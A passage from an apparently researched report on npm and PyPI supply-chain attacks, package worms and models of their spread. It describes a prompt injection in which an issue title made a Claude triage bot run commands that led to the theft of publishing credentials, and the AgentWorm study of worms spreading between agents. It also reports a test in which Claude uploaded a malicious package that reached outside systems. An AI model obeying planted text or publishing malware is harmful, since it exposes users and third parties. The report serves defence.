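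*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found similar behaviour in tests of coding agents, which followed setup instructions without questioning package names, sources or versions and installed from untrusted registries almost every time. The same models recognised the attacks when asked to look for them. A short security prompt and an automatic check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap between the attacks the models could recognise and those they caught during setup.

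Asking the model to be careful helped here but barely helped in PinTrace, probably because a strange registry address is visible in the command and a known flaw in an old version is not. Malware in a new release of a genuine package from the right registry isn't visible there either, so a more suspicious agent would have had little evidence of the LiteLLM and axios attacks.

People make the same mistake with unregistered names. A researcher at the security company Aikido found instructions in documentation to run an npm package that didn't exist, and admitted that they would have approved the installation without checking it. The researcher then found dozens of such names and registered 14 of them before anyone else could.

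Quick downloads don't prove that agents were responsible, either. Sophos describes a test in which Claude found instructions to install a Python package that wasn't on PyPI, wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real registry. The package reached 15 systems outside the test in about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs packages from PyPI to analyse them, and the malware used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. The start-up's experiment is more convincing because it recorded which programs had started the installations.

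### Cline CLI and the agent that sorted its mail

On February 17, 2026, someone used a compromised npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI, a command-line coding agent. The attacker had added an install script that put the latest version of another agent, OpenClaw, on the machine. The Hacker News reports about 4,000 downloads in roughly eight hours, or about eight a minute. The exposure window was nearly twice as long as in the Nx attack, perhaps because nothing visibly broke. The attack did little harm because OpenClaw isn't itself malicious and the script didn't start its background service.

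Nothing in the download figures shows that agents installed the release. If an agent played a part, it was at the publishing end. Cline's developers had set up Claude to sort new issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone can post on GitHub, and had given it more permissions than it needed. The security researcher Adnan Khan had worked out how an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker puts hidden instructions in the title of an issue, and Claude runs commands as a result.
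2. The commands fill the project's cache, a store of files that its build jobs reuse, with junk until GitHub deletes the legitimate files.
3. The attacker's files take their place.
4. The nightly release job picks them up at around 2 a.m. UTC and runs them, which exposes its publishing credentials. These gave the same access as the ones for production releases.

The Hacker News concludes that this is what happened, although nobody had identified the attacker at the time. No person had to approve any step between the posting of the issue's title and the theft of the token. A conventional script that sorts issues by keyword could also have had too many permissions, but it would not normally have run new commands because of a sentence in a title.

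### Skills that fetch their code later

The script in Cline installed the latest OpenClaw, so the version depended on the day it ran. Agent skills can work the same way. A skill's instructions may include running a program that is not part of the skill, which the agent downloads when a task needs it. This deferred dependency is not in the skill's files when a user approves them or a scanner checks them, so an attacker can publish the malicious program weeks later without changing the skill.

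Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that once a user has approved a skill, it can later download code, read and write files, and open network connections without asking again. In December 2025 security researchers exploited this to run live ransomware through a skill. How much damage a skill can do depends on the agent program, because some programs run skills in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and others give them all the user's permissions.

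The large skill marketplaces don't require a security review, and attackers have taken advantage of that. In February 2026 they compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace. Another campaign, in July, stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens. It reached more than 1.7 million installations, though that number may count some machines more than once.

Aikido found an accidental deferred dependency. A language model had invented an npm package name, which spread as people and agents copied skills between projects. Nobody had published the package, so Aikido registered the name with a harmless placeholder. The name had spread only to minor projects, but an attacker who registered it first could have reached all of them at once.

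A skill that has been on a machine for six months can therefore install a package published six minutes ago. Checking the skill's age would miss this, so the package's age is the one that matters.

### What is specific to AI agents

Ordinary automation also installs packages quickly, and it is enough to explain the axios infection after 89 seconds. Both agents and people can be careless. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, found at least one sign of a security problem in 38.9% of 4,022 agent-written pull requests, and 82.3% of these signs concerned supply-chain integrity. But people had introduced 67.6% of the genuine passwords and keys that leaked in the same projects.

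The clearest difference is that an agent may install a package because of text it reads, such as a recommendation on a web page. A CI server runs commands that somebody wrote in advance, and a person who follows such a recommendation has at least decided to run the command. The unclaimed-names experiment showed agents installing packages this way on real company networks, and Khan's work on Cline showed that text from a stranger could make an agent run commands on a build server.

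Agents probably also install packages on computers where this used to be rare. The average computer in Bloom's data received 70 agent-installed packages a month, and many of those computers presumably belong to people who don't write software. Bloom gives no figures from before the agents arrived, so the increase is an inference.

None of these studies shows that agents install newer releases than people or CI servers do, or that they get infected more often per package installed. The evidence on versions is mixed, since models write old version numbers in some formats and leave the version out in others. Settling the matter would require comparing how old releases are when agents, people and CI servers install them for similar work, which a company can do with its own logs.

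### Measuring one's own agents

The basic measure is a release's age at installation, meaning the time from its upload to its installation. The malicious LiteLLM release was about six minutes old when it reached the FutureSearch laptop. If a malicious release stays available for three hours, users and agents can only install it while it is less than three hours old, unless a local cache keeps serving it.

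1. Log every installation with its time in UTC, the machine, the registry, the package and the exact version. Include transitive dependencies, one-off runners such as uvx and npx, and the tool servers that agents start.
2. Record the chain of programs that started it, so that agents, CI jobs and people can be told apart. A company proxy can log downloads from many machines, but it can't see this chain and misses packages that come from a cache on the machine itself. Monitoring software on each machine can fill both gaps.
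3. Look up the upload time of the exact file and subtract it from the installation time. On PyPI, the release's own date isn't enough, because a release can receive new files for 14 days.
4. Count each release only once per machine. Treat a CI job that starts from an empty disk each time as one machine.
5. Note whether the version was the newest one available at that moment.
6. Note whether a person saw the package's name and version before any of its code ran. One click that approved everything in advance doesn't count.

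The fifth step is necessary because age also depends on how often a package's developers publish. If they publish once a year, even an agent that always takes the newest version will usually install something months old. That agent would look safe in the log but would still install a malicious release as soon as one appeared. *YUL* (2026), which tests coding agents on 60 tasks across six kinds of package, similarly compares each agent's choice with the package's latest release on a fixed date.

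The sixth step measures whether anyone had the chance to object, which doesn't guarantee a proper check. Aikido's researcher pointed out that npx's confirmation prompt looks the same for malware as for a legitimate tool. Reviewers can also miss more obvious problems. Sakib and colleagues found that automated and human reviews together missed 81.1% of the leaked passwords and keys.

The ages will range from minutes to years, so they are best plotted on a logarithmic scale, with separate curves for agents, CI and people. Each curve should show the share of installations below each age. Its height at three hours is the share of installations in which the package was young enough to have come from a three-hour exposure window. An average would hide this share because a few very old packages can dominate it.

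### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company logs its installations for a week and, after removing repeats, finds 200 by agents and 200 by CI jobs, which nobody watches.

| Age at installation | Agents | Agents, seen by a person | CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 hours | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 hours to 1 day | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| 1 to 7 days | 24 | 6 | 36 |
| Over 7 days | 160 | 40 | 140 |
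| Total | 200 | 50 | 200 |

Agents installed 3% of their packages within three hours of release and 8% within a day. For CI, the shares were 5% and 12%. People saw a quarter of the agents' installations, including 4 of the 16 that involved releases less than a day old. CI made another 24 installations of releases that new, so if the company blocked them only for agents, the rule would miss 24 of the 40.

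Suppose the log also shows that 110 of the 160 oldest releases the agents installed were the newest versions at the time. If an attacker had published a malicious release of one of those packages just before the agent ran its command, the agent would have installed it unless the version was pinned. A plot of ages would not show this risk, because the releases installed were old.

One week is too short to conclude that this company's CI is riskier than its agents. The true share could plausibly be about 1% to 6% for agents (6 of 200 installations) and about 3% to 9% for CI (10 of 200). These ranges overlap, and they should be wider if a single command installed several of the packages. A few months of logs would give a better answer, especially if the company also counted commands separately from packages.

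## How package worms spread

The malicious releases of LiteLLM and axios could only harm machines that installed those packages. A package worm also uses the machines it infects to publish infected releases of other packages. Removing the first package may not stop the attack, because the worm may already be spreading through other maintainers' packages.

### The infection loop

The worms that have hit npm since September 2025 all work in roughly the same way:

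1. A developer, a CI server or an AI agent installs an infected release, and the malware runs, usually through an install script.
2. The malware searches the machine for credentials, including any that can publish packages.
3. It publishes an infected release of each package that those credentials control. It leaves the original code in place, so the package still works.
4. Somebody else installs one of these releases, and the loop starts again.

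Once a package worm is running, it can spread without further action by the attackers. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports that the November 2025 worm copied itself from its own files and needed no connection to the attackers' server, so blocking that server would not have stopped it from spreading.

In June 2026 attackers used one maintainer's account to publish more than 20 infected releases in under three seconds, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026). Most of the delay in a worm's spread comes from waiting for somebody to install an infected release. A build server that always takes the newest version may install one within minutes, while a project with a lockfile may not install one for weeks.

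Many victims can't pass the worm on, because their machines hold no publishing credentials. In November 2025 an engineer at the software company Trigger.dev installed an infected package about 16 hours after the worm's releases appeared. The laptop had no npm publishing token, and the company required a second login factor for publishing, so the worm infected none of the company's packages. The attackers still used the engineer's GitHub login to copy repositories hundreds of times and overwrite 199 branches.

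If a victim can publish packages, how far the worm can spread from there depends on how many packages their credentials control, which may be anywhere from one to more than a hundred. The registry can interrupt the spread by removing infected releases, refusing uploads that contain known malware or cancelling publishing tokens.

AI agents could speed up a worm by installing packages more often and with nobody watching. If companies give agents publishing credentials, the share of victims who can publish packages could also rise. But none of the victims whose accounts appear below has traced an infection to a package installed by an agent.

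### The worms in figures

Times start at the first malicious release, except for Postman, where they start at the build that installed the worm. A dash means no reliable time is available.

| Attack | Infected packages | Infected releases | First public alarm | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | About 195 | Over 500 | – | – |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | 796 | 1,092 | – | 5 to 11 h for Postman's packages |
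| SAP, April 2026 | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| TanStack wave, May 2026 | 169, including 42 from TanStack | 373, including 84 from TanStack | About 30 min | TanStack's later that evening |
| Miasma at Red Hat, June 2026 | 32 | 95 | – | Most within 2 h |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | About 450 | 1,381 to 2,251 | 43 min | From 1 h 4 min; some still up after 7 h |

### Shai-Hulud and Shai-Hulud 2.0

GitHub learned of the Shai-Hulud worm on September 14, 2025, and removed more than 500 infected packages, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. GitHub was probably counting versions, which would make the two figures agree.

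npm also blocked uploads that contained the malware's known markers. This cut off step 3 of the loop for every victim at once, including those who didn't yet know they were infected. It works best when all copies of a worm look alike. Miasma, which appeared nine months later, encrypted its payload differently for each infection, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*, so a filter that looked for exact copies would have missed it.

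Shai-Hulud 2.0 followed on November 24, 2025. It ran before a package was installed rather than after. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, says this greatly increased the number of machines affected. According to BeyondMachines, counts of infected packages range from 492 to 1,000. The best-supported figure is 796 packages and 1,092 releases, from Datadog Security Labs, which merged seven companies' lists and removed duplicates. The worm infected at most 100 packages with each stolen token.

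Postman, which makes tools for testing web services, published the times for one full cycle of the worm's spread. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* dates the infection of packages from AsyncAPI, a separate software project, to 00:04 UTC. At 05:00 an automated build at Postman installed them because it lacked a proper lockfile. The build had a token that could publish 17 of Postman's packages without a second login factor. Within fifteen minutes the worm had published three infected versions of each, 51 in all.

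Corgea puts the first malicious AsyncAPI packages at 03:16, so the worm may have waited from under two hours to nearly five for Postman's build. Either way, the wait was much longer than the time spent publishing.

Postman's staff heard about the strange releases at 08:05 and cancelled the token at 08:32, more than three hours after the worm had finished using it. At 10:11 they withdrew 13 of the packages. npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that other public packages depend on, so the other four stayed up until npm's staff removed them at 15:56. Chehab puts the exposure at about six hours, but going by these times, the last four packages were available for nearly eleven. Infected packages from the analytics company PostHog were available from 04:11 to 09:30, according to ilert.

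The worm may not have caused all 796 infections. PostHog traced the theft of its npm token to a malicious commit, and Datadog concluded that the attackers had probably started from several places. Datadog saw the last infected release appear at 18:00, perhaps because npm had begun to block new ones. The engineer's machine at Trigger.dev was infected at about 20:27, nearly two and a half hours later. People can therefore still be installing infected releases after a registry has stopped the worm from publishing new ones.

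### SAP and TanStack

Malware that can spread doesn't always spread. On April 29, 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of a group of SAP's JavaScript packages and infected four of them with a worm. Snyk had seen no other infected packages when it published its analysis, but the analysis was early and more packages could have been infected later.

The attack on TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites, spread much further. TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote a detailed account on the day of the attack, May 11, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. The attackers proposed a code change on GitHub, and an automatic check ran their code, which left malicious files in a cache that the project's release job also used. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release job. The job loaded the poisoned cache and ran the malware. Adnan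 Khan had documented this way of poisoning a cache in 2024, and attackers probably used it against Cline as well.

The malware published one infected version of each of 42 packages at about 19:20 UTC and another at 19:26. An outside researcher raised the alarm at about 19:50. Linsley says detection took roughly 20 minutes, but by that timeline it took 24 minutes from the second batch and nearly 30 from the first.

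TanStack then ran into the same npm rule as Postman and could withdraw almost none of the packages, because other packages depended on them. At about 20:30 it asked npm to remove them, and half an hour later it began to mark them as deprecated, which warns people but doesn't stop them from installing the packages. npm removed the files later that evening, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. The rule protects projects from losing a package they need, but here it left malware available for longer.

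By the next day, the wave had reached at least 169 packages and 373 releases on npm and PyPI, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). Those totals appear to include TanStack's packages, which would leave 127 infected packages from other publishers. Of those, 65 belonged to the automation company UiPath, so a few large publishers can account for much of a worm's total.

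Linsley thinks TanStack was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack easier to notice. A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for hours longer. AI had no known part in the break-in, but the attackers signed their malicious commit "claude", with a made-up GitHub address, presumably because maintainers are used to seeing commits from coding agents.

### Miasma and the 105 seconds

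In May 2026, people who claimed to belong to TeamPCP, the group blamed for the TanStack attack, published the worm's source code. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that several copycat campaigns followed. Miasma, a variant of the worm, hit Red Hat's npm packages on June 1. Help Net Security reported that nobody yet knew whether TeamPCP or copycats were responsible.

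Microsoft (2026) counts 32 infected packages and lists 95 infected versions. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a compromised GitHub account. The packages belonged to the web interface of Red Hat's cloud console. Red Hat's customers were protected because it released no new version of the console during the attack.

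Miasma tried to spread to other maintainers' packages, but Microsoft's list includes only Red Hat packages. GitHub cancelled every npm token that could publish without a second login factor, which may have helped contain the worm. Cancelling them all works even when nobody knows which tokens the worm has stolen, but it also interrupts honest publishers who rely on such tokens.

Three of the 32 packages have names ending in "mcp", so they were probably tool servers for AI agents. LiteLLM's malware reached the FutureSearch laptop through a server of this kind.

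On June 5, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in 105 seconds, between 16:00:50 and 16:02:35 UTC, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*. News reports about Miasma often mention this figure, which measures how quickly GitHub's software switched off a list of repositories. It doesn't show how fast the worm spread. It also can't show how fast GitHub contained the attack, because the timestamps don't show when the attackers got in. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* misreads it as a measure of containment.

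It isn't certain that Miasma was in the GitHub repositories Microsoft disabled. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that an attacker planted the worm using credentials that were stolen in May and hadn't been replaced. But OpenSourceMalware, one of the sources for that story, called the link to Miasma circumstantial, and HaystackID considers the malware's presence in the repositories unproven.

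Whatever its cause, the shutdown broke other companies' builds, because one of the disabled repositories contained a build step they use to deploy programs to Microsoft's cloud.

### ChainDrop, minute by minute

The ChainDrop worm began on August 4, 2026, with keyv, a JavaScript package for storing data. Attackers had taken over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer, Jared Wray, and used it to infect 11 of Wray's packages. The worm infected another 433 packages. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), from the security company StepSecurity, gives a detailed timeline.

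| Time (UTC) | After the first release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:37 | 32 min before | Attackers add the malware to keyv's public repository |
| 09:35:00 | 0 | keyv 6.0.0 appears on npm |
| 09:38:13 | 3 min 13 s | First infected package from another publisher |
| 09:40:17 | 5 min 17 s | The malware runs on a build server of the open-source project Backstage |
| 10:17:44 | 43 min | First public alarm |
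| 10:39 | 1 h 4 min | npm starts to remove infected releases |
| About 11:15 | 1 h 40 min | keyv returns to its last clean version |
| 13:20 | 3 h 45 min | 444 packages infected so far |

If the worm published the package at 09:38, one pass through the loop took at most 3 minutes 13 seconds. But the attackers may have used credentials they already had, so this timing isn't firm evidence that the loop runs that fast.

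According to Likhith's times for each organisation, 12 of the 444 packages already had an infected release when someone gave the first public warning at 10:17. Another 398, about 90% of the total, were infected later, and the remaining 34 have no individual time. Most of the later infections would probably not have happened if npm had been able to block the worm's uploads at that point. Blocking them should have been possible, because the main malicious file was identical in every infected package, even though the small program that launched it came in two versions.

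npm's two changes from July, the scan of new releases and the block on unapproved install scripts, might have helped. But either the scan wasn't yet covering every release or it missed this one, and ChainDrop's install script could still run on machines that used an older version of npm or another installer that ran these scripts.

The number of infected packages overstates how many times the worm spread from one publisher to another. Five npm namespaces, led by ServiceTitan's with 141 packages, account for 363 of the 433 infected packages. Two of the five, @onereach and @or-sdk, may well belong to the same company. The worm needed credentials from only about a dozen organisations, each of which gave it access to many packages at once. Counting publishers rather than packages therefore gives a better estimate of how fast it spread from victim to victim.

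Published totals for the Keyv attack vary widely. HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* gives 434 packages and 1,381 versions. TechRadar's headline gives over 1,300 packages, but its article quotes 868 packages and 1,381 versions, so the headline figure must be versions. The 868 is probably a counting error, since it is exactly twice 434. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly describes the 1,300 as package versions. StepSecurity counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions on the evening of the attack, and Integrity360 gives 452 and 2,251.

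The number of packages is therefore close to 450. The number of versions is less certain, partly because the worm republished dozens of old versions of some packages.

### How far ChainDrop's malware got

keyv has over 150 million downloads a week, but far fewer machines would have installed the malicious version. The attackers numbered it 6.0.0, and npm's default version range doesn't move from version 5 to version 6 automatically. The infected releases of two other popular packages, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, had ordinary bug-fix numbers, so they would have reached more projects.

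StepSecurity searched about 44,000 runs of public build jobs over eight hours for connections to the attackers' server. It found 15. Five were its own tests, and the other ten all belonged to Backstage, a tool for building internal developer websites. The sample covers only public projects that use StepSecurity's monitoring, so it is weak evidence about private companies. Unit 42 saw the worm run in ten separate environments.

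Backstage had a lockfile, but the affected tests didn't use it because they created a new application each time and installed the latest version of everything. An agent that sets up a new project for each task may also install the latest versions. Likhith found no evidence that Backstage lost any credentials. The jobs held only a temporary GitHub token, which expired when each job ended, so the worm had nothing there it could use to publish more packages.

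ChainDrop made more use of AI tools than the earlier worms did. It stole login details for Claude, Codex, Cursor and other tools, and it added files to victims' repositories under the name "claude". Like the hooks the attackers had placed in keyv's own repository, these files were meant to run the malware whenever someone opened the project in the VS Code editor or started Claude Code in it. A cooldown on new packages can't prevent this kind of infection, because the infection doesn't involve installing a package.

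Only half of that mechanism worked in the version that Unit 42 examined. The Claude Code hook started a program that looked for the malware in the wrong folder and didn't find it, while the VS Code hook found it. Likhith describes both hooks as ways to get infected, but his list of the planted files shows the main malicious file in only one of the two folders, which supports Unit 42's finding. An attacker could easily fix the mistake, so it would be unwise to treat the Claude Code hook as harmless.

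Some infected packages, including an AI development kit from the photo-editing company Picsart, were still available more than seven hours after their release. The worm also complicated the cleanup of machines because it could install a monitor meant to run further code if the victim revoked the stolen GitHub token.

### Why valid provenance records didn't stop the worms

After the first Shai-Hulud attack, GitHub urged projects to adopt trusted publishing, in which a project's build server proves its identity to npm and receives a temporary credential for each release. The project then doesn't keep a long-lived npm token that malware could steal. npm can also attach a provenance record, a signed statement of which repository, commit and build process produced the package.

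The system makes a developer's laptop much less useful to a worm, which is why Trigger.dev switched to it after its incident. But it also lets anyone who controls the build process publish, as the TanStack, Red Hat and keyv attackers all did.

At TanStack, the malware ran inside the legitimate release job and took the temporary credential from the server's memory. The tests had failed, so the job's normal publishing step never ran, but npm accepted the malicious releases anyway. At Red Hat and keyv, the attackers put malicious code into the repository and let the project's own release process publish it. keyv's provenance record was accurate and identified the attackers' commit. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) explains that such a record covers the build, not the source code.

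Microsoft says the records on packages that Miasma republished were forged. Unit 42 rejects the word "forged" for ChainDrop, which contained a routine to publish and sign an infected release from inside the build process of OpenSearch, a search engine. Unit 42 never saw the routine run, but the signature would have been genuine because the package would have come from that process. A signature check that can catch forgeries would still accept a genuine record from a build process that attackers control.

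Provenance records can still help catch simpler attacks. The attackers who poisoned axios used a stolen npm token, so their releases had no record. Likhith calls the missing record the clearest warning sign in that case. A company could reasonably refuse a release without a record if the package's earlier releases had one, but it shouldn't let a valid record exempt a new release from its cooldown or its malware scan.

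GitHub has closed some of the routes into build processes. According to GitHub, since June 2026 less trusted jobs can no longer change the cache that release jobs use, and a standard build step refuses by default to fetch outsiders' code in the situations attackers most often exploited. These changes would have made the TanStack attack much harder, but they wouldn't have stopped ChainDrop, whose attackers already controlled the maintainer's GitHub account.

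Requiring a person to approve each release would have been a better defence there. Linsley pointed out in May that trusted publishing includes no such check, and npm introduced its optional approval queue the same month. With the queue switched on, keyv's attackers would also have needed the maintainer's second login factor for npm. The maintainer would still have had to check the release closely, because the attackers had prepared for a review. They added a fake test that made the new install script look intentional, then deleted it 21 minutes later, shortly before the release.

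## Calculating how fast a worm grows and how soon it must be stopped

A package worm dies out if each infection causes, on average, fewer than one new infection, so defenders can stop it without preventing every infection. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, or R. If R is above 1, an outbreak can grow until it runs out of victims or somebody intervenes. How quickly an outbreak grows or declines depends on the generation time, which is the average time from one infection to the infections it causes.

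Most of the mathematics comes from studies of internet worms between 2001 and 2003. Those worms tried internet addresses at random and broke into any computer that had a particular security flaw, without anyone having to install a package.

### The logistic model and Code Red

Code Red infected about 360,000 Microsoft web servers on July 19, 2001. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its growth with five symbols:

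- N is the number of vulnerable servers, which they treat as fixed.
- a is the proportion of those servers that the worm has infected.
- t is the time in hours.
- K is the number of vulnerable servers that one infected server can find and infect per hour at the start, when nearly all of them are still uninfected.
- T is the time at which half the vulnerable servers are infected.

At any moment, N × a servers are infected. Each one finds K vulnerable servers an hour, but a proportion a of those already have the worm, so only K × (1 − a) are new victims. The number of new infections in a very short time dt is therefore:

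N da = (N a) × K (1 − a) × dt

Dividing both sides by N and dt gives the logistic equation:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Its solution is:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

This is an S-shaped curve. While a is small, the number of infections grows almost exponentially and doubles every 0.693/K hours (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). Growth slows when most of the servers the worm finds already have it.

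Staniford and colleagues fitted the curve to the hourly number of connection attempts that one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, received from outside. The best fit had K = 1.8 and T = 11.9, or just before noon US Central time. With these values, the worm had infected only 0.1% of vulnerable servers by 8 a.m. and would have looked like a minor problem, but it had infected 3% by 10 a.m., 54% by noon and 98% by 2 p.m.

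N cancels out of the equation, but it still affects K, because random guesses succeed more often when there are more vulnerable servers. Paxson's *Malware* (2017) gives the example of an infected computer that tries 250 addresses per unit of time. If 2% of them lead to a vulnerable server, its contact rate is 5. For Code Red, about one address in 11,930 led to a vulnerable server. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) uses a rate of six attempts per second, or 21,600 an hour. Dividing by 11,930 gives 1.8, the same K that Staniford and colleagues got from the curve.

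When Code Red started spreading again on August 1, K was only about 0.7. The worm's code hadn't changed, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of what it was in the first outbreak. Fixing some servers had also slowed the worm's spread among the rest.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90% of its potential victims within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that each infected computer initially infected about seven others a minute. That is about 420 an hour, over 200 times Code Red's rate. Slammer spread faster because it fitted into a single packet of data and could send copies as fast as the network would carry them, while Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried.

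The published doubling time for Slammer is 8.5 seconds, but the logistic model gives about 6 seconds when K, the infection rate, is seven a minute. The model's doubling time is 0.693/K, while the published figure is roughly 1/K. For Code Red, the published doubling time is 37 minutes, and the model gives 23 minutes when K is 1.8 an hour. With either doubling time for Slammer, people had no chance of stopping it. Many networks began filtering it within an hour, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that even the earliest filters came long after nearly every vulnerable computer was infected.

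Slammer followed the logistic curve only at first. After about three minutes it was sending 55 million packets a second, and the copies were competing for bandwidth, which lowered K. A package worm is unlikely to clog the internet like this because its copies stay on a registry until they are installed. Paxson distinguishes worms, which spread by themselves, from viruses, which usually spread more slowly because a person has to do something each time. A package worm is somewhere in between because it has to be installed, but a build server or an AI agent can install it without a person.

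### Clean-up, reinfection and the threshold

The logistic model assumes that an infected computer stays infected forever. The SIR model, named after its three groups (susceptible, infected and removed), adds clean-up. If S is the number of susceptible computers and I the number of infected ones, then:

dI/dt = β I S/N − γ I

Here β is the contact rate, which Staniford and colleagues call K, and γ is the rate at which infected computers are cleaned. A computer stays infected for 1/γ hours on average. At the start, S is almost equal to N, so the number of infections grows only if β is greater than γ. The reproduction number is therefore:

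R = β/γ

Code Red's contact rate was 1.8 an hour, so defenders would have had to clean each infected server within 33 minutes on average to keep R below 1. If cleaning took a day, R would have been 43. Thousands of servers still had the security flaw six weeks later, according to Moore, Shannon and colleagues in *Internet Quarantine* (2003).

In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), cleaned computers can catch the worm again, so the outbreak settles at a level where new infections and clean-ups balance. Setting β(1 − i) equal to γ, where i is the infected proportion, gives i = 1 − 1/R. With R = 3, two thirds of computers are infected at any time. In the SIR model with the same R, the outbreak ends because computers in the "removed" group can't be reinfected, but about 94% of computers have been infected by then.

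The SIS and SIR models can both apply to the same package. On the FutureSearch laptop, the LiteLLM malware came back when Cursor restarted, as in the SIS model. After a registry removes an infected release, a clean machine can't download it from the registry again, so the SIR model fits better. Cached copies and stolen credentials can still cause reinfection.

The model in *E-UDE* (Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar, 2026) includes reinfection after incomplete clean-up, network congestion and the defenders' response. On Code Red data, its error was about 66% smaller than that of a simpler equation. Some of the improvement may come from a neural network added to capture whatever the equations miss, so a model can fit a past outbreak very well without identifying which defence would have stopped it.

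### The AgentWorm projection

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, applied the SIS model to a worm that spreads through messages between AI agents. They projected that it would infect about 95% or more of a population of 40,000 OpenClaw agents, with R between 21 and 32. They measured how often the attack succeeded in a test environment, but assumed values for the other two inputs, the number of agents each agent contacts and how quickly people clean up infections.

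Their formula is:

R = ln(1 + k × s) / −ln(1 − g)

In this formula, k is the number of contacts per interaction cycle, s is the attack's success rate, and g is the share of infected agents that people clean in each cycle. The logarithms convert changes per cycle into continuous rates. Zhang and colleagues set k at 5 and g at 5%, while s ranged from 40% to 84%, depending on the language model. When s is 40%, the formula gives ln(3) / 0.0513, or about 21.

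The table applies the same formula to different inputs. The 63% is the average success rate across all the models.

| Contacts per cycle (assumed) | Cleaned per cycle (assumed) | Success rate (measured) | R | Infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 40% | 21 | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 84% | 32 | 97% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 1.6 | 37% |
| 5 | 50% | 84% | 2.4 | 58% |
| 1 | 5% | 63% | 9.5 | 90% |
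| 1 | 50% | 63% | 0.7 | 0% |

Switching from the most resistant language model to the least resistant multiplies R by 1.5, while raising the clean-up rate from 5% to 50% divides it by more than 13. The high projection therefore depends much more on the assumed clean-up rate than on anything the experiment measured.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent clean-up can't contain the worm by itself. That is true for the clean-up rates they tried, but in their formula R falls below 1 if people clean more than 67% to 81% of infected agents per cycle, depending on the language model. Cleaning that many might be easy if a cycle lasts a week and impossible if it lasts a minute. Because they measure time in cycles rather than hours, responders can't get a deadline from the projection. They expect the worm to spread more slowly in practice than in their tests, because people may notice it and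 some agents have stricter settings.

### How quickly defenders had to react to internet worms

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated two ways of containing a worm like Code Red: blocking the address of each infected computer, and content filtering, which blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code. They counted a defence as fully effective if, with 95% certainty, no more than 1% of vulnerable computers were infected after 24 hours.

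To contain the simulated worm, address blocking had to take effect within 20 minutes of each infection, while content filtering could start up to two hours after the outbreak began. The worm tried ten addresses a second, so each infected computer found a new victim about every 20 minutes. A computer blocked at 20 minutes therefore infected about one other on average (R = 1), and one blocked sooner infected fewer.

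Content filtering gives defenders more time than address blocking because they only have to identify the worm once. They can then block every copy, including those on computers that nobody knows are infected. The deadlines shrink as the worm gets faster. To keep infections to 10% when a worm tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to start address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

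These times assume every network takes part. When 75% of customer networks filtered the Code Red-like worm after two hours, it still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable computers. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%. But against the worm that tried 100 addresses a second, even the 100 largest providers couldn't keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. Their networks covered 99.7% of the routes between the networks with vulnerable computers, and the worm spread through the remaining 0.3%.

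When a registry removes one publisher's infected releases or cancels one stolen token, it is doing something like address blocking, because it has to repeat the step for each new victim. Rejecting every upload that contains the worm's code is like content filtering. But Moore and colleagues point out that content filtering works no better than address blocking if every copy of a worm needs its own signature, as Miasma's copies might have.

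A registry such as npm also has an advantage that internet providers lacked, because it can filter every package uploaded to it. But a worm can still get around that filter through company caches, other registries and infected project files. Stopping the spread may not end the harm. Shai-Hulud 2.0 was built to shred a user's files if it could neither spread nor send out stolen data, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

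### A branching model for packages

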